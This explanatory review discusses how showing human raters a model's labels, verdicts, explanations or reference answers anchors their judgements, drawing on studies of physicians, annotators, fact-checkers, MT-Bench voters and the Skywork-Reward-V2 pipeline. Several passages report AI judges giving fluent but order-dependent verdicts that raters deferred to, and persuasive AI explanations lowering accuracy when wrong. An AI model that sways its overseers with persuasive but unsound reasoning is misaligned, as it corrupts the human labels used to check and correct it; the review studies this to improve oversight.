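Physicians can still score below models even when they have more time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a harder OpenAI test from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians. OpenAI designed the test and evaluated its own models on it, but Claude Opus 4.7, from its competitor Anthropic, also outscored the physicians, with 47.0.

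### Spotting errors in a reference that is usually right

A rater who could write a better answer than the reference has some chance of noticing its mistakes. When the reference is better than anything the rater could write, a rater who disagrees with it is usually wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a model's answer with citations and could change their own. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

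The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying it. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that found a larger gap between the model and the physicians. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without had 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

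In Chanda and colleagues' study there were 219 cases in which either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, but not both. The model was the one that was right in 171 of them, or 78%. This share grows as models improve. If the rater is right with probability p and the reference with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

$$P(\text{reference right} \mid \text{exactly one is right}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}$$

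With the physicians' p of 0.708 and the model's q of 0.875, the formula gives 74%, close to the actual figure. If the model were right 99% of the time, the formula would give 98%, so a rater who overruled the reference at every disagreement of this kind would be wrong about 49 times out of 50. Deferring is sensible unless the rater has a specific reason to think the reference is wrong, but a rater who always defers will never catch an error in it.

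The physicians did use such reasons. In 48 cases they had been right and the model was wrong. They judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer in 25 cases, and kept their own answer in 23 of these. In the remaining 23 cases they thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer, and they gave up their correct answer in 15. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may simply have been harder. But the result fits Nakano and colleagues' warning about persuasive sources, and a strong-model reference with a clear explanation could have the same effect.

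Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

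These physicians were answering questions or classifying images, whereas a preference rater only has to choose between two answers. That can be easier, such as when both candidates agree on the point the reference gets wrong. It is harder when one candidate repeats the reference's mistake and the other avoids it, because the better answer then looks wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also had a judgement of their own to defend, which a rater may lack, because they recorded their answers before seeing the model's. This also let the researchers count how often physicians gave up a correct answer.

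## Annotators shown a model's labels before giving their own

To save time, annotation projects often have a language model label each item before a person accepts or corrects the label, reversing the order used in the dermatology study. The model's suggestion can then shape the person's judgement from the start. A few projects avoid this, such as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), whose annotators see the model's output only after making a first judgement. Because a label is short and fixed, researchers can count how often people repeat the model's label.

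### Labels for community conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read quotes from recorded community discussions and ticked the themes that applied. One set of 200 quotes came from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions, and had 20 possible themes, such as "Family & Friends". Another 200 came from Boston conversations before the city's 2021 mayoral election, and had 41 possible themes. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

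The control group saw only the quote and the possible labels. Three other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested options highlighted in colour. The researchers ran all four conditions on the New York quotes. They then repeated the plain text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They also ran the control and the plain text version with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

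The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, people averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. Part of the increase may come from the time the assisted groups spent rating the suggestions. These groups also reported that they were more confident in their answers and understood the task better.

Annotators adopted most of the labels GPT-4 suggested. The table shows the average share of GPT-4's labels for a New York quote that people also gave, by how many of the five annotators had to agree on a label.

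| Annotators who gave the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure in the bottom row, 38%, comes from the group that saw highlighted labels. Schroeder and colleagues describe the change from 8% to 38% as a rise in full agreement, but it covers only labels that GPT-4 had suggested and leaves out any other label that all five people gave. When Llama made the suggestions, 65% of its labels were given by at least three of the five people and 30% by all five.

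Researchers often treat the majority label as correct and score models against it. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives labels that people did not or misses labels that they did. GPT-4 scored .47 against the control group's majority labels and .79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the increase came from the difference in the human labels. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same way.

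The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. In the control group, 4 of the 200 quotes received the label "Basing decisions on data" from a majority of annotators, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for health decisions. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, 19 quotes did, and the label tied for second most common.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Those who were told rated the suggestions about as helpful as the other groups did and took almost exactly as long as those who saw the plain heading. The overlap at the three-of-five threshold varied by six percentage points across the three formats, so disclosure can't have reduced it by more than that. Some people who saw the plain heading may have guessed that the labels came from AI.

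### Why the attention checks stayed the same

Each worker's quotes included two check questions, and the failure rate, 11.6% overall, did not differ significantly between the New York groups. This is some reassurance that people shown suggestions still understood the task, but little evidence about anchoring, because the researchers deliberately chose easy checks. In a trial without suggestions, 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed on the correct label for each New York check. Anchoring has the least effect when the answer is obvious and is most dangerous for quotes on which reasonable people differ, which the checks excluded by design. Someone who copied every suggestion would also pass whenever GPT-4 got the easy question right.

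However, the higher overlap does not necessarily mean the labels are worse. People choosing from 20 labels will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt*, a model caught several correct labels that the annotators had missed. The control group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is also an imperfect standard, because agreement among unassisted workers was only low to medium. To tell reminders from anchoring, researchers need either a trusted answer key or a comparison between people who see different suggestions.

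### Two parsers and three answer keys

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested five MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent several more months labelling the grammar of English sentences. For each word, the students gave its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. The researchers made three answer keys for 360 sentences. For the first, one student labelled each sentence from scratch and a second student corrected the labels. For the other two, students corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar, without knowing where the labels came from. One of these keys started from the output of the Turbo parser and the other from that of the RBG parser.

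If seeing the parsers' output had only reminded people of correct labels, each parser should score about equally well on both parser-based keys. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser's dependency and relation both matched the key.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled from scratch, then corrected | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
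| RBG's output, corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers scored equally well on the first key, but each scored higher than the other on the key built from its own output. Scoring each parser against its own key reduced Turbo's measured errors by about 39% and RBG's by 32%, and reduced measured part-of-speech errors by about half.

The labels the students corrected were also worse than those made from scratch. For each sentence, the one student who had not worked on it ranked the keys' labels wherever they differed, without knowing which key each came from. These judges preferred the from-scratch label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, when a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed. It was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the label.

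This suggests that agreement between two models is more useful than a single model's suggestion. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, treats agreement between independent models as a sign of quality. When the models disagree, it shows people both outputs, partly to reduce anchoring.

The parsers made far more mistakes than a leading language model would on the same task today, so drifting towards their labels introduced more errors. But the students were also better trained than most preference raters and had to mark each word as approved or corrected, so training and mandatory checking evidently don't prevent anchoring.

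### When agreement rises

Developers usually take high agreement as a sign that raters understood the task, which assumes that the raters judged independently. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same suggested labels, and Schroeder and colleagues make the same point. This warning applies, for example, to the experts who checked an AI agent's steps while seeing three models' labels.

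A simple example shows the problem. Suppose two raters working alone each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Now suppose both see the same wrong label, follow it without checking 80% of the time, and otherwise judge as before. Each picks the better answer only 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.7), yet they agree more often:

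$$0.14^2 + 0.86^2 \approx 0.76$$

If the label had been right, the raters would have agreed 89% of the time. Agreement therefore rises whether the label is right or wrong, and filtering by agreement would keep most of the wrong labels. Agreement can also fall even when the label influences the raters. If they followed the wrong label only half the time, they would agree 55% of the time, slightly less than if they hadn't seen it.

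Seeing a model's labels sometimes barely changes how often annotators agree. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators marked the emotions in 40 short texts with a model's labels in view, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. Without the labels, they agreed only slightly less often but took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the labels visible for the remaining 160 texts. The time saved contrasts with Schroeder and colleagues' result, but two people and 40 texts are too few to show much about anchoring.

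### Fact-checks with a known answer

When a task has a known answer, researchers can tell helpful influence from harmful influence. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using about 72 people in each of ten groups. Their main results concern the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, so participants had unusually many chances to follow bad advice. Participants also saw repeated warnings that the information could be misleading.

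The table shows people's accuracy with six of the nine kinds of help, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. Without help, their accuracy was 71.3% on sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% on those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
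| Verdict | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing everything helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Converting the published regression result into a percentage suggests that accuracy fell from 61.5% to roughly 43% when the AI was wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

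Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful, and even correct, when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. People drew better conclusions when the AI's conclusion was left out. The opposing arguments did no measurable harm, but they may have been too long to read, at twice the length of the next longest version.

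Showing annotators only the model's verdict is the condition closest to an ordinary suggested label. The result fell just short of statistical significance, so a label alone may still mislead people. They may defer more when the label comes with a confidence score or an explanation. Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

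The team offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Practice changed the results more. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the hardest sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. An aid that helps new raters may therefore no longer help them a few months later.

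An earlier experiment with a much weaker model found a similar pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to mislead. Explanations from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 59% to 74% overall. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who read Wikipedia passages. Reading the passages took two and a half times as long as reading an explanation.

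A second opinion weakens an anchor, but it also reduces the benefit of a correct first opinion. Si and colleagues also showed some people two explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. When the single explanation was wrong, people were more accurate with both explanations than with the single explanation alone (56% versus 35%). When it was right, they were less accurate with both (73% versus 87%), because they could no longer just accept the model's answer.

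How easily people notice a wrong suggestion also depends on the kind of error. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures and inserted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. People sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Starting with three wrong figures did not make people more careful later.

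People marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the correct ones, which suggests that extra work discourages disagreement. But the study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions affected accuracy. Some of the errors people missed were in tables they would probably have misread anyway.

### When experts prefer the draft

Counselling experts gave better feedback when they started from a model's drafts, according to their peers. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, wanted detailed feedback on how volunteers had replied to people in distress. The experts had to say whether each reply was appropriate and, if it wasn't, explain what it should have aimed to do, list what to improve and write a better reply. They did this from scratch for one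 set of ten conversations and by editing GPT-4's drafts for another.

The three experts then judged one another's work. The researchers excluded one expert for inconsistent quality. The other two preferred feedback that started from a GPT-4 draft in 61.1% of comparisons, preferred feedback written from scratch in 19.3%, and had no preference in 19.7%. With GPT-4 drafts, the average quality score rose from 3.54 to 3.96 out of 5, and scores varied less. Both the preference and the higher scores were statistically significant.

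This is good evidence that a draft can improve open-ended writing by qualified people. Chaszczewicz and colleagues suggest that drafts spared the experts from writing everything and let them concentrate on GPT-4's mistakes. The experts also added goals that GPT-4 had missed and rephrased its suggested replies.

It does not show that the experts' judgement stayed independent. In an earlier pilot, all three experts had rated GPT-4's unedited feedback 5 out of 5, so much of the improvement may have come from the draft alone. The main comparison did not include unedited drafts, so it could not show what the experts added. The two judges had also edited GPT-4's drafts themselves and may have come to like its way of giving feedback.

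The result is compatible with anchoring, because an expert who moves towards a good draft can produce better feedback. Berzak and colleagues' students moved towards suggestions that were often worse than their own labels. For a developer, the quality of the model's output therefore matters as much as how strongly it influences people. But feedback also has many acceptable versions, so a good draft can influence an expert without leading to a wrong answer, whereas a preference label allows only a few choices and a slight influence can reverse it.

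### From a suggested label to a reference answer

Raters shown a suggested label for a preference pair could accept it without reading either answer, but raters given a reference answer still have to compare both candidates with it before choosing. While comparing, they may notice that the reference is wrong or that a candidate is good in a different way.

How much the rater still has to decide depends on the prompt. If a user asks for 15% of 240, the reference gives 36, and the candidates give 36 and 34, the reference identifies the better candidate almost as clearly as a label would. If the user asks for a condolence message, the reference does not establish which candidate is better, although a long, warm reference may make a short candidate seem cold. A reference with a clear final answer is therefore more like the verdicts and explanations that misled Jain and colleagues' workers than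 the quotations that helped them.

The rise from 40% to more than 80% in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly a reference would affect preference labels. The effect could be similar for prompts with a short factual answer and is probably weaker for open-ended ones. It is also harder to measure, because a wrong reference favours whichever candidate shares its mistake, rather than always favouring the same candidate as a wrong suggested label does. Researchers would have to measure how closely each candidate resembles the reference and separate that resemblance from quality, as the translation researchers tried to do by counting edits.

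## Raters who compare two answers with a model's comments in view

The most direct test of reference bias in preference labelling would randomly assign raters to compare the same pairs with or without seeing a strong model's answer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Jain and colleagues came closest, but the raters in their fact-checking experiment checked single sentences. The team chose sentences over whole responses because trustworthy correct labels were easier to collect. Such labels are even harder to collect for pairs, since one answer may be more accurate and the other clearer, and people can reasonably disagree about which is better.

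A few projects have had raters compare two answers with other model-written text in view, such as a verdict, a list of differences or an analysis of what the user wanted. None of them reports what raters would have chosen without that text.

### Voters who disagreed with GPT-4

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. They wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two anonymous answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4's choices matched the voters' 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

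When voters disagreed with GPT-4, a notice showed them its verdict and reasons without naming the model, and asked whether the judgement was reasonable. Voters could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and change their vote. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. In the other 41%, they called it reasonable but kept their vote, which suggests that many of these pairs were close calls.

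The MT-Bench team took this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people make better judgements. That could be right. Suppose two people and GPT-4 prefer answer A, while a third person prefers B. Only the third person sees the notice, and changing that vote makes it agree with the other two. But the team did not report whether the changed votes moved towards the majority, and most of the questions had no answer key to check the votes against.

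Voters saw only GPT-4's arguments, so the team also could not separate the effect of a good argument from that of a merely fluent one. GPT-4 could argue for either side. In one of the paper's examples, about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever answer came first, each time explaining that the winner was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. In a deliberately hard test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. For its main results, the team counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders, but it does not say whether the judgements shown to voters had passed that check. Some voters may have deferred to a verdict that GPT-4 would have reversed if the answers had swapped places.

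Because people who agreed with GPT-4 saw no notice, votes could only move towards its verdict. This matters for the headline figure of 85%. The description of the voting screen does not say whether that figure uses votes from before or after the notice. If it uses the changed votes, the original agreement would have been about 77%, since 77% plus a third of the remaining 23% comes to 85%. (The 81% agreement among voters might have shifted too.)

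Even the votes people cast before seeing a notice were not fully independent of GPT-4's arguments. Each person judged at least 20 questions, and someone who has read several of those arguments may start applying the same standards to the next pair of answers.

In MT-Bench, voters could also see a reference solution while comparing two answers to some questions, such as those on maths and reasoning. The team does not say who or what wrote these solutions. It used GPT-4's own answers as references when GPT-4 was the judge, so the voters may have seen model-written ones too. The paper does not compare these votes with votes cast without a reference solution.

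### A list of differences, shown after the first judgement

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected preference pairs about whether AI agents protect private information. In one scenario, a healthcare administrator asks an agent to email a school about a child's eye test. Raters read two versions of the email, mark whether each leaks sensitive information or leaves out something relevant, choose the better one and explain why in at least 12 words.

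Raters see a model's comparison of the two emails only after submitting their labels, preference and explanation, which they can then revise. The comparison lists the information in each email and identifies what appears in only one. Tamber and colleagues did not ask the model to judge what was private or relevant, and they placed a line above the comparison warning raters that it may be incorrect and encouraging them to disagree. The researchers wanted to let raters correct oversights without anchoring their first judgement.

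The dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs. The paper does not report how many annotations changed after the comparison appeared, or in which direction, so the effect of the comparison is unknown.

A list without a verdict can still steer raters. On the paper's sample screen for the eye-test scenario, the comparison has the words "financial difficulties" in bold, and the family's money troubles are the sort of detail a rater should flag as a leak. The comparison also states that one email copies in the school nurse, which the user hadn't asked for, and this comes close to calling it a fault. On the same screen, the annotator marks the copied-in nurse as a leak and gives the same reason. Without the earlier version of the annotation, a reader can't tell whether the annotator noticed this alone or picked it up from the comparison.

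The comparison probably influenced raters' judgements of omissions the most. Raters saw the two emails but not the records the agent had searched, so they mostly recognised an omission when the other email included the missing detail, and the comparison lists those details. Raters were also unsure about omissions to begin with. They marked 16.5% of emails as leaving something out and agreed with one another 75.8% of the time, but two people marking that share at random would agree about 72% of the time.

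Preferences may have been more stable. Raters agreed on 78.1% of them. The team had kept only pairs in which a majority of model judges favoured the same email, which removes many close calls.

### An analysis of the question, shown from the start

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese platform RedNote trained a model to answer search queries. RedNote's raters see the query, the candidate answers, the notes the search retrieved and a model's analysis of what the user wants. Wu and colleagues say this context grounds judgements in accurate information instead of the rater's intuition. The raters score each answer on points such as accuracy and safety, then rank the answers side by side.

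The analysis describes what a good answer should do, without giving a verdict or an answer. It is written by the model in training, whose answers the raters are judging. If the model misreads a question, its analysis and its answer may share the mistake. One RedNote user asked which gate to use to reach Baixi, a scenic area on Changbai Mountain, and a baseline model gave directions for the mountain's West Slope. If the model had also written an analysis saying that the user wanted the West Slope, the wrong directions would have looked like a good match to raters who saw both.

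The retrieved notes can mislead raters too. In January 2026, another user asked when a song would be free to listen to. Some of the notes were announcements of its radio premiere in August 2025, and the baseline model told the user to tune in. A rater who checked that answer against the notes would have found support for it, even though the premiere was months past. Wu and colleagues present both examples to compare models and do not say how raters labelled them.

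Human-written answers may be at a disadvantage when raters can see a model's comments. A model's answer follows its own analysis of the question, while a person may have understood the question differently and answered it just as well. The team's main test of overall preferences used 2,800 pairs drawn from earlier versions of the model and from human writing.

Wu and colleagues describe a second arrangement meant to limit anchoring. A "Blind Group" scores responses using only the query and the answer text. An "Assisted Group" also sees the reasoning and cited evidence of the reward system, a set of LLM judges and fixed rules that scores answers during training. This helps the assisted raters spot false claims that sound plausible. When the two groups' scores differ, senior experts decide.

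This is close to the missing experiment, although the assisted raters saw a judge's reasoning instead of a reference answer. Wu and colleagues do not report how far the groups' scores differed or whether they assigned raters at random. They also don't say which groups used the screen with the analysis and notes. If the Blind Group used it, only the reward system's reasoning was hidden from those raters.

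Wu and colleagues do not say which group labelled the 2,800 test pairs, and this affects how to read their main result. On about 86% of those pairs, the reward system gave the higher score to the answer that experts preferred, compared with 71% and 72% for two alternative methods. If some of those experts had read the system's reasoning first, the comparison would favour it, much as GPT-4 scored far better against annotators who had seen its suggested labels.

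### Timing and content

The table sets out when raters saw each kind of material and what it contained.

| Material | When raters saw it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in Zheng and colleagues | After voting, if they disagreed with GPT-4 | A verdict with reasons |
| Reference solutions in Zheng and colleagues | While comparing the answers | An answer, author not stated |
| Comparison in Tamber and colleagues | After a full first judgement | Facts about both answers |
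| Annotation screen in Wu and colleagues | While comparing the answers | An analysis of the question and retrieved notes |
| Assisted Group in Wu and colleagues | While scoring the answers | The reward system's reasoning and evidence |

A strong-model reference shown from the start most resembles the MT-Bench solutions, whose effect is the least documented. The projects also differ in task, raters and subject, so comparing them can't show whether the timing or the content of the material matters more.

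Other work also suggests that it matters when raters see the model's output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. In *WhoSaidIt*, Duolingo's project on what short texts reveal about their speakers, annotators work without the model's output to avoid anchoring. A senior expert who sees the output then reviews some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagree, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

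GPT-4o still had some influence on the first labels in *WhoSaidIt*, because it had helped to summarise patterns in older labels, and experts turned those summaries into the annotators' guidelines. Like the notice in MT-Bench, reviewing disagreements also catches only mistakes that the model did not share. The senior expert partly made up for this by auditing a random selection of the other labels.

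Withholding the model's comments until a rater has made a first judgement protects that judgement only if the developer keeps it. If the rater then revises the label and the developer trains on the revised label alone, the comments still influence the training data.

### What two recorded judgements can show

A developer who keeps raters' judgements from before and after they see the model's comments can count how often raters move towards or away from the model's view. If raters were only correcting slips on a second look, some changes should go each way. A strong tendency towards the model's view suggests that the comments caused the changes, though the comments may have been right. To make this comparison, the developer has to show the comments to every rater, including those who already agree with them.

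With correct labels for at least some pairs, the developer can also tell whether the changes helped. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that there are no ties, and that raters only ever switch towards the model. Let *d* be the share of pairs on which the rater and the model disagree at first, *s* the share of those disagreements in which the rater switches, and *q* the share of switches in which the model is right. Then

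$$\text{change in accuracy} = d \times s \times (2q - 1)$$

MT-Bench suggests roughly 0.15 for *d* and 0.34 for *s*. If the model were right in 60% of the switches, about 5% of all labels would change to match the model, and accuracy would rise by about one percentage point. If it were right in half of them, the same number of labels would change and accuracy would not improve. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the final labels would see closer agreement with the model.

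Tamber and colleagues could try this on the 30 pairs they labelled themselves, by comparing their labels with raters' first and revised ones. Thirty pairs are too few to detect a small effect but could reveal a large one. Where no correct labels exist, other raters' first judgements are a useful substitute, because switches towards what most people chose unaided are more likely to be corrections.

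The first judgements also give a fairer measure of agreement between raters. *PrivacyAlign* let raters edit their labels before saving them, so the comparison may have affected its published agreement figures. Each of its raters labelled only six pairs, so they had less chance than MT-Bench's raters to pick up a model's standards over a session.

Changes after a reveal are an imperfect measure of anchoring. Some raters would change their minds on a second look without any help, as happened when ten participants repeated their own comparisons three days later. Others may defend a choice they have just explained in writing, or keep it because changing it means rewriting the explanation. Raters who know help is coming may also take less care the first time. The number of switches can therefore overstate or understate how strongly the same text would have influenced raters if they had seen it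 from the start.

Raters' independent first judgements are useful even if they never see the model's opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes combining labels from people and AI raters as an alternative to giving people AI assistance. Jain and colleagues tried this on their fact-checking task, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of unaided people otherwise. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either the AI or the people alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict.

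The combination worked because people and the AI often made different mistakes. If raters see the model's verdict before judging, they are more likely to repeat its mistakes, so combining their labels with the model's helps less.

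## Skywork-Reward-V2: raters who may consult frontier models

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, let its raters consult the leading language models of early 2025 while they judged preference pairs. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how much this help improved a reward model compared with unaided labelling. Their test is the closest published evidence on how reference answers from a strong model affect preference data, but the raters' help included much more than model-written answers.

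### From 40 million pairs to a curated set

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In over 99% of these pairs, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. Many of the labels were unreliable. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the team's starting data barely improved a reward model, so the team spent most of the project working out which labels to trust.

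The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered roughly a million pairs, starting with 80,000 that Skywork had already published. Language models attached five notes to each pair: the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human raters judged some pairs and corrected the notes attached to them, which produced "gold" labels, while a panel of language models judged others to produce "silver" labels.

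In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the human rater's choice, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

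where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a narrowly correct one (*p* = 0.6) four, and a confident one (*p* = 0.9) only one. The search compared the conversations and the notes, but not the answers.

Each model on the panel then judged each new pair several times, with up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. The team combined these verdicts within each model and then across models to label the pair.

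This procedure treats every mismatch with a gold label as the reward model's mistake. Suppose a rater consults a model, accepts its wrong answer and picks the worse candidate, while the reward model scores the pair correctly. The search would retrieve eight similar pairs, and the panel might receive the rater's mistake as an example of good judgement.

Fewer than 20 people, including some of the authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost 10 to 70 US cents. This small set guided the sorting of all 40 million pairs, so a habit shared by a few raters could have affected a very large dataset.

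### Two consistency filters and 14 million flipped pairs

The second stage used two consistency filters and no human raters. The filters keep a pair only if its label agrees with a trained reward model or an LLM judge.

The first filter used the best reward model from stage one. If that model scored the chosen answer higher, the pair needed no further labelling. Otherwise, the LLM judges labelled it again. The second filter used a "gold" reward model, which the team had trained only on pairs that people had verified. A pair was kept if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the LLM judges. About 26 million pairs remained.

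The team then tried reusing the other 14 million pairs with their labels flipped, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one, and released the result as an experimental model. On seven benchmarks, the main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8, and the version that also used the flipped pairs averaged 88.6.

To check the filters, people judged random samples of the kept and flipped pairs. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped labels. If those rates hold for all 40 million pairs, only about 59% of the original labels matched human judgement, and flipping raised the share to 88%. That would explain why adding unchecked pairs had helped so little.

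Flipping is riskier than discarding, however, because when a filter rejects a correct label, discarding only loses the pair, while flipping adds a wrong label to the training data. At the measured rate, about 1.1 million pairs would have been mislabelled this way. Liu and colleagues do not report their sample sizes, and they write elsewhere that they lacked the resources to verify the flipped pool rigorously.

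The benefit also depended on human guidance. After eight rounds of the first stage, flipping raised the average score from 79.0 to 83.0. When the team repeated those rounds with no human labels to guide the language models, flipping raised it only from 74.2 to 74.5.

### What the raters could consult

The protocol allowed search engines, specialised models for mathematics or code, and a long list of general models:

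- OpenAI's GPT-4o and all its "o-series" reasoning models
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet
- xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3
- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Raters had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code they were checking. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model for a label, and they remained responsible for the final judgement. Liu and colleagues therefore call the result human annotation. Nvidia, by contrast, barred the raters of its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset from using language models at all.

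A rater could ask a model to answer the user's prompt, which would produce a strong-model reference. The rater could also ask which candidate is better, which would produce a suggested label, or ask the model to fact-check a single sentence. Liu and colleagues do not report how often raters did each of these, or how often they overruled the model.

The ban on full reliance is also hard to apply to pairs beyond the rater's knowledge. A rater who can't follow a proof can't independently confirm the model's verdict on it, however carefully they read that verdict. The team found that models were more reliable than its raters on mathematics and coding questions, and that for some specialised pairs the only practical options were a model with tools or hiring experts.

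To save time, the team sent pairs tagged as objective to language models in batches beforehand, so raters often did not have to consult a model themselves. Each query contained the conversation and one of the two answers, and the model marked that answer correct or incorrect. Raters still generally read the answers.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer says Canberra and the other Sydney. If the model marks the first correct and the second incorrect, it has in effect given the rater a suggested label rather than a reference answer. If it marks both correct, the rater has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity. Because the model judges one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't affect its verdict, as it did in MT-Bench.

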